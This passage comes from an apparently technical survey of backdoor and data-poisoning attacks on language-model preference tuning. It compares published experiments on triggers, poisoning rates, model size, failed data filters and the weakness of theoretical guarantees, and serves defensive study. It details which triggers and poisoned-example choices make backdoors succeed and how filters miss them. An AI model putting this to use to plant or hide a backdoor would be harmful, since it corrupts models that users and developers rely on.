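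The effect of content injection varied widely by model and by subject. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of the planted mention by 0.7 percentage points in one model and by 82 in another. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, mentions of Trump rose by 96 points and mentions of Tesla by only 4. Swapped labels damaged helpfulness and instruction-following much more than truthfulness and honesty.

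For three models, Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of how often the planted word appeared:

log(frequency) = a · (poisoning rate) + b.

The frequency of the word grows exponentially with the poisoning rate. In the six fits, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by between 1.8 and 6.2. By the same formula, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would raise the frequency by only 6% to 20% of its original value, which was usually well below 1% of answers. This suggests that very small amounts of poison have little effect, although the researchers conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially.

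The fit must also fail at higher poisoning rates. For Llama-3 and the word "Trump", it predicts that 3% poisoning would put the word in 189% of answers, but the observed increase was 86 percentage points. This was the loosest of the six fits. The relation is a useful summary of the middle of the range, but it doesn't establish a safe poisoning rate or predict when an attack will succeed completely.

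The choice of trigger can matter as much as the choice of model. At the same poisoning rate, the attack raised Llama-3's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points when the trigger was the everyday question and by 97 points when it was a rare word. This fits the earlier point that a trigger is more dangerous when honest data rarely contain it. Rando and Tramèr found no such difference between triggers, but all of theirs were unusual strings of characters.

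A trigger can also work in forms that the attacker never used in training. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues stated the current year in every prompt and corrupted the pairs dated 2024 and 2025 but not those dated 2022 and 2023. Llama-3 then gave unhelpful answers to prompts dated 2026 and 2027 as well, but normal answers to prompts dated 2020 and 2021. Searching the training data for the exact trigger would therefore miss some of the prompts that cause the behaviour.

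LLaMA-2 lost an average of 30 points in the targeted qualities when tuned with ordinary DPO, and 23 with IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. With Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random label flips, it lost 29, so the correction gave almost no protection against labels that an attacker had chosen to reverse.

### Model size

The 2025 conference version of *PoisonBench* covers 22 models and finds that larger models are not reliably safer. The preprint gives detailed results for 21. The table compares the smallest and largest model in six families. For content injection, it shows the percentage-point increase in how often the planted mention appears, and for swapped labels, the drop in the targeted quality, in points on a reward model's scale.

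| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Content injection | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 14 billion | 8.0 and 78.3 | 16.3 and 30.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 and 14 billion | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 billion | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 billion | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |
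| LLaMA-2 | 7 and 13 billion | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |

Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to content injection. Larger models were more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. When labels were swapped, the larger model lost more in all six families. This may be partly because larger models start with better answers and so have more to lose, but it is no evidence that size protects them.

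In other experiments too, size did not reliably protect models. Rando and Tramèr's two model sizes became vulnerable at about the same rate, both as reward models and after PPO. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a reward model with 770 million parameters was vulnerable, as was their main one with 3 billion. In Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack on supervised data and PPO, only the smallest model was safe. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to retain the backdoor through tuning.

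Nearly all of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most were much smaller than the models that leading companies now offer. Extrapolating from them is risky because a larger model may learn a planted rule from fewer examples, but may also be better at telling an unusual pair of labels from the rest of its training data.

### Filters and annotators

Developers normally inspect their data before training, but the main experiments left out this step. Some researchers later added automatic filters, with poor results. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried several existing defences. None worked consistently, and their attack on the safety reward model still succeeded nearly every time. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods that had caught poisoned images in other research. Two look for unusual examples in the model's internal representations or gradients, and the third removes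 the pairs with the highest loss. All three missed most of the poisoned pairs.

High loss is a poor warning sign because a trigger is easy to learn. By the time the developer looks at the losses, the model may already predict the poisoned labels well. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' test, removing the pairs with the *lowest* loss caught 60% of the specially chosen poisoned pairs, but few of the random ones. In Wu, Hong and colleagues' supervised experiments, poisoned examples also had lower losses than almost all clean ones, so a filter for low losses would have separated them nearly perfectly. Nobody has shown that such a filter would still work against an attacker who expected it.

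The experiments also use a narrow range of data. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all used the same harmlessness pairs from Anthropic, which date from 2022 and contain answers by older models. In a company's own pipeline, annotators would compare answers from the model in training, and an attacker could adapt to those answers. These differences might make an attack easier or harder. Few studies repeat training runs with different random seeds, so small differences between attacks may be due to chance. *Best-of-Venom*, for example, reports the spread across target entities rather than across repeated runs.

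The usual checks for stealth can also miss obvious failures. Rando and Tramèr report that harmlessness on clean prompts stayed the same as poisoning increased. But in several of their published sample answers, models trained with 10% poisoned data answered clean prompts with only an ellipsis. An empty answer is harmless, so the reward score didn't reflect the failure, but users would have noticed it at once. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced useless text even without an attack.

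No experiment tested the simplest protection, which is to have different people write the prompts and label the answers. Rando and Tramèr simulated a process in which the same person does both jobs for a given prompt, but they remark that separating the jobs would make sense. If an attacker controlled 5% of the people in each role and the developer paired them at random, the attacker would control both the prompt and the label for only 0.25% of the examples. Honest annotators would label the answers to the attacker's other triggered prompts, and those labels would train the model to behave safely when the trigger appears.

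## The published attacks measured against the guarantees

By altering 212 of about 42,500 preference pairs, Rando and Tramèr moved a reward model most of the way toward contradicting its honest labels. Each kind of guarantee would limit the effect of an attack this size at some setting, which is a penalty weight, an amount of noise or a number of voting models, depending on the guarantee. Calculating those settings shows what trade-offs the protection would require.

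### The protection each attack would require

Suppose a developer trains only a linear reward layer on fixed features of length at most 1 and adds a quadratic penalty of weight λ to the average loss. Replacing k of n pairs moves the parameters by at most 4k/(λn) and the reward gap between two answers by at most twice that. If an attacker replaces 212 of 42,500 pairs, the gap moves by at most 0.04/λ, or 0.02/λ if the attacker only flips labels. A λ of 0.04 keeps the move within 1 in both cases, but a move of 1 can still turn a 73% preference into an even split.

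Under differential privacy, k changes multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). To keep any outcome's probability from more than doubling, ε must be at most (ln 2)/k, or about 0.0033 for 212 pairs. Ma and colleagues count an added or deleted record as a change, so the formula also covers attackers who add pairs.

With voting, an altered pair can switch two votes and an added pair can switch one. Certifying even a unanimous verdict therefore takes at least 4k + 1 models against k altered pairs and at least 2k + 1 against k added pairs.

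The table applies these formulas to several published attacks. The attack sizes come from the papers, but the last three columns are calculations that are not in any of the papers. For DPO, the λ column assumes a log-linear policy with β = 1.

| Attack | Corrupted pairs | Poisoning rate | λ that keeps the gap within 1 | ε that prevents more than doubling | Voting models, and pairs for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
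| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 212 altered | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.0033 | 849, with 50 pairs |
| Rando and Tramèr, language model after PPO | 2,130 altered | 5% | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 8,500, with 5 pairs |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 850 altered | 2% | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 3,400, with 12 pairs |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | 3,490 added | 1% | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 7,000, with 50 pairs |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 2,020 added | 4.6% | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 4,000, with 11 pairs |

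The required penalty strength λ depends on the poisoning rate, and the required ε depends on the number of corrupted pairs. Guarding against the attack by Sanderson and colleagues therefore requires a λ twice as large as the Stanford attack does, but allows an ε about four times as large.

A λ of 0.04 would make the reward model very slow to learn. If 1% of the pairs concern one topic, share no features with the rest and have unanimous labels, they could produce a reward gap of only 0.4, which is a 60% preference. Protecting the policy takes an even larger λ. If the weight τ on the KL penalty is 0.1, moving a reward gap by 1 changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of 22,000. Keeping that factor below two would take a λ of nearly 0.6.

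Ordinary preference tuning has almost no penalty of this kind. Jiang and colleagues train on about 161,000 pairs in a single pass, with batches of 64, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a standard optimiser's default weight decay of 0.01. Over roughly 2,500 steps, weight decay shrinks each parameter by about 0.001%. The model stays near its starting point because training is short and the steps are small. For a deep network, only the much weaker non-convex stability cap accounts for training length and step size.

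The ε in the table is just as far from the values used in practice. Jiang and colleagues use 0.5 and 1 for their own method and 16 for private SGD. At ε = 0.5, the cap allows more than a doubling after two changes, and after 212 changes the multiplier is about 10⁴⁶. Their guarantee would not cover Rando and Tramèr's attack in any case, because it protects only labels and the attackers also edited the prompts.

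Lowering ε to 0.0033 would make the labels almost useless. Randomised response would keep 50.08% of them and flip the rest, so 42,500 labels would carry about a tenth as much information as one unaltered label. Adding noise to the finished parameters would not work either. For the linear reward model with λ = 0.04 and 4,096 features, the standard noise vector for pure differential privacy would have an average length of about 2,900, while the fitted parameter vector can be no longer than 2.7.

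Voting would leave the labels unchanged, but each of the 849 models would learn from only 50 pairs, which is too few. The certificate would hold only on prompts where all the models agreed, and such agreement would be rare with labels as noisy as those from InstructGPT's contractors.

The table has no column for the theorems stated in terms of the number of flipped labels, because applying them requires the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target, which the attack papers do not report. Most of these attacks also changed or added text, which those theorems do not cover.

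### A bound and a measurement for the same model

These settings are so extreme partly because the guarantees assume the worst possible attack on the worst possible dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* both proves a bound for a log-linear policy and attacks such a policy, so we can use it to see how much that assumption matters.

The clearest case is DPO with trimming and a penalty of λ = 0.001, after a targeted attack on 30% of 160,000 labels. With the penalty included, the paper's bound on the distance from the clean parameters becomes

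(clean bias + surviving attack + λR)/(data curvature + λ),

where R is the radius of the region in which training stays. The features have length 1 and β is 1, so each pair's impact score lies between 0 and 2. The bound depends only on the highest 30% of the scores and the one just below them. If these are all 1, the clean bias is at most 0.6 and the surviving attack at most 0.43. The clean parameters lie about 20 from the reference, so R is at least 20 and λR at least 0.02.

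The formula uses the lowest data curvature possible anywhere in the region. A pair with a score of 1 can reach a margin of 20 in that region, and at that margin its curvature is only about two billionths, so nearly all of the denominator comes from the penalty. The bound is then about 1,050 for the parameters and 550,000 for the KL divergence. Scores a tenth as large would still give a KL bound of about 7,500.

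The parameters moved a distance of 21.2, and the measured KL divergence was 0.118. The KL bound is nearly five million times that divergence, and two steps of the proof contribute roughly equal factors to the excess. First, the parameters moved a fiftieth as far as the proof allows, which accounts for a factor of about 2,500 because the KL bound squares the distance. Second, a distance of 21.2 allows a divergence of up to 225, about 1,900 times the measured value. This step assumes that the features of the possible answers can have a variance of 1 along the direction in which the parameters moved. The measurements imply an average variance of about 0.0005, so the parameters moved mostly in directions that hardly distinguish one answer from another.

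The paper measures the divergence from the clean policy to the attacked one, while its theorem bounds the divergence in the opposite direction. This does not affect the comparison, because the proof covers both directions. More importantly, the bound holds for every prompt, while the measurement is an average over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate answers each. At least 98 of each prompt's candidates come from a pool of answers to the training prompts. The policy could have shifted more on some prompts, or among answers outside the candidate set.

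The attack accounts for only part of the measured shift, since the penalty alone moved the policy more than half as far. But in the bound, the penalty's bias contributes only about 2% of the numerator.

### Why successful attacks do not contradict the theorems

An attack can contradict a theorem only if the attacked model meets the theorem's assumptions. The stability caps calculated above require fixed features and a quadratic penalty, and Rando and Tramèr's reward model had neither. They added a linear layer to a LLaMA-2 model that they had already fine-tuned on the poisoned data, so the corrupted pairs had influenced the features before reward training began. Their stated reward loss has no penalty, and the cap grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

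Differential privacy does not depend on the model's architecture, so its guarantee can hold for a deep network. But it requires training with noise, and the models in the table had ordinary training, so their failure is not evidence of how well private training resists poisoning.

Even a convex loss does not guarantee a useful limit on how far flipped labels can move a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proves this with a flat loss, where a constant gradient shift of length b moves the parameters by ηbT after T steps of size η. At β = 1, flipping 212 of 42,500 labels can shift the average gradient by 0.01. With the paper's learning rate of 0.25 and 100,000 steps, a constant shift of that size would move the parameters by 250 on the flat loss.

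Fixed features can also make a backdoor harder to learn. Suppose adding a trigger to a prompt adds the same vector to the features of every answer. A reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, so in a linear model the added vector cancels out and the trigger doesn't change which answer scores higher. To learn the backdoor, the model needs a feature that responds to the combination of the trigger and a harmful answer. Fixed features may respond weakly to that combination, but a network that trains its features can strengthen the response.

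Rando and Tramèr's measurements fit this explanation. They compared the reward gap on each test pair with and without the trigger. In the clean model the two gaps were strongly and positively correlated, but the correlation became negative as the poisoning rate rose. The more strongly the poisoned model favoured the harmless answer without the trigger, the more strongly it tended to favour the harmful answer with it. The network appears to have learned to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present, which the linear model in this example cannot do.

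The caps for log-linear policies do not show whether a fully trained network is safe from corrupted labels, and no one has yet proved comparable caps for networks that train their features.

### Why average accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs lowered the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model on triggered prompts by 31 percentage points. The clean test could not detect this drop because it contained no triggers.

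Including a few triggered prompts in the test set would barely help detect the backdoor. If 0.5% of the test prompts contained the trigger and had honest labels, the backdoor would lower overall accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. Each test set had about 2,200 pairs, which gives a standard error of almost one percentage point. Detecting a drop of 0.15 points reliably would take more than 300,000 pairs.

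If a developer sets aside part of the collected data for testing, the test set will also contain the attacker's labels. On triggered pairs, the clean model agrees with about 27% of the reversed labels and the poisoned model with about 57%, so the backdoor would slightly raise the measured accuracy.

Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Wu, Hong and colleagues tuned two models with DPO on data that included 10% poisoned pairs. Both models still improved on the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark, even though they had learned to prefer the planted answer on nearly every poisoned pair.

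Training that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Horwitz and colleagues propose, could help with rare failures that are correctly labeled. On poisoned prompts, however, the labels mark the harmful answer as the good outcome, so a risk measure calculated from them would not count the backdoor as a failure.

### Number or share of corrupted pairs

According to the theory, how a developer trains the model determines whether harm depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of corrupted pairs. If it depends on the rate, the developer can dilute an attack by collecting more honest data, but if it depends on the number, extra data on other subjects will not help.

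For a log-linear policy with a fixed penalty on the average loss, the stability cap depends on k/n. If the developer weakens the penalty in proportion to 1/√n, the cap depends on k/√n. The privacy cap at a fixed ε depends only on k.

The effect of poisoning can also depend on the number of poisoned pairs, rather than their share of the data, when training makes a single pass of plain gradient descent. With step size α and batches of B pairs, each pair moves the parameters of a log-linear policy once, by at most 2αβ/B. If no honest pair shares the trigger's features, k poisoned pairs can move the parameters up to 2αβk/B in the trigger's direction, however many honest pairs there are. Language models usually train with more complex optimisers, but preference tuning often makes only one pass.

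Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. At 3% with two passes of PPO, the model saw about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats. At 5% with one pass, it saw about 2,130, yet the backdoor was stronger.

This comparison does not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned pairs, because the dataset was the same size in both runs. The 3% run had fewer distinct poisoned pairs, about 1,280 against 2,130, and a less thoroughly corrupted reward model. The result shows that repeating poisoned prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones, but not what would happen if the developer added honest pairs.

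The two attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues come closer to testing whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate. The rate was more than four times higher in the Anthropic data than in the Stanford data, yet the two poisoned reward models preferred the planted answers about equally often. This is only weak evidence that the number matters more, because the datasets differ in content and, even without poisoning, the model trained on the Stanford data favoured the planted answers far more often than the one trained on the Anthropic data.

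The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with model size, up to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

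Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Neither experiment used preference labels. If the pattern also held for preference tuning, Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisoned pairs would corrupt a reward model about as well if they made up only 0.02% of a dataset of a million pairs.

A number of poisoned documents that is enough to implant one behaviour may be far too small for another. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a run that poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is about 100 million tokens, hundreds of times more than 250 documents of ordinary length would contain. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on only 22.5% of tests, even though a test counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

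Later preference tuning did not remove that backdoor. The attack still succeeded 24.2% of the time after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, though these figures come from a single run. A limit on the effect of corrupted preference labels would not cover this attack, because the poison was already in the model when preference tuning began.

Which examples an attacker poisons can matter as much as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports backdoor experiments on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 that varied which examples were poisoned while keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack's success rate on new triggered inputs ranged from 3% to 80%. These experiments also poisoned fine-tuning data rather than preference labels.

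This variation is a reason not to treat a published threshold as a safe limit. There are more than 10⁵⁷⁰ ways to choose 212 pairs from 42,500, and most experiments try one random choice for each setting. A guarantee has to cover every choice, so part of the gap between bounds and measured shifts may come from attacks nobody has tried.

No published preference-tuning experiment appears to keep the number of corrupted pairs fixed while varying the number of honest ones. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, defined the size of their attacks as fractions of one dataset. A direct test could add the same 212 poisoned pairs to 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 honest pairs, and repeat each run with different sets of poisoned pairs so that an unusually strong or weak set does not hide the effect of dilution.
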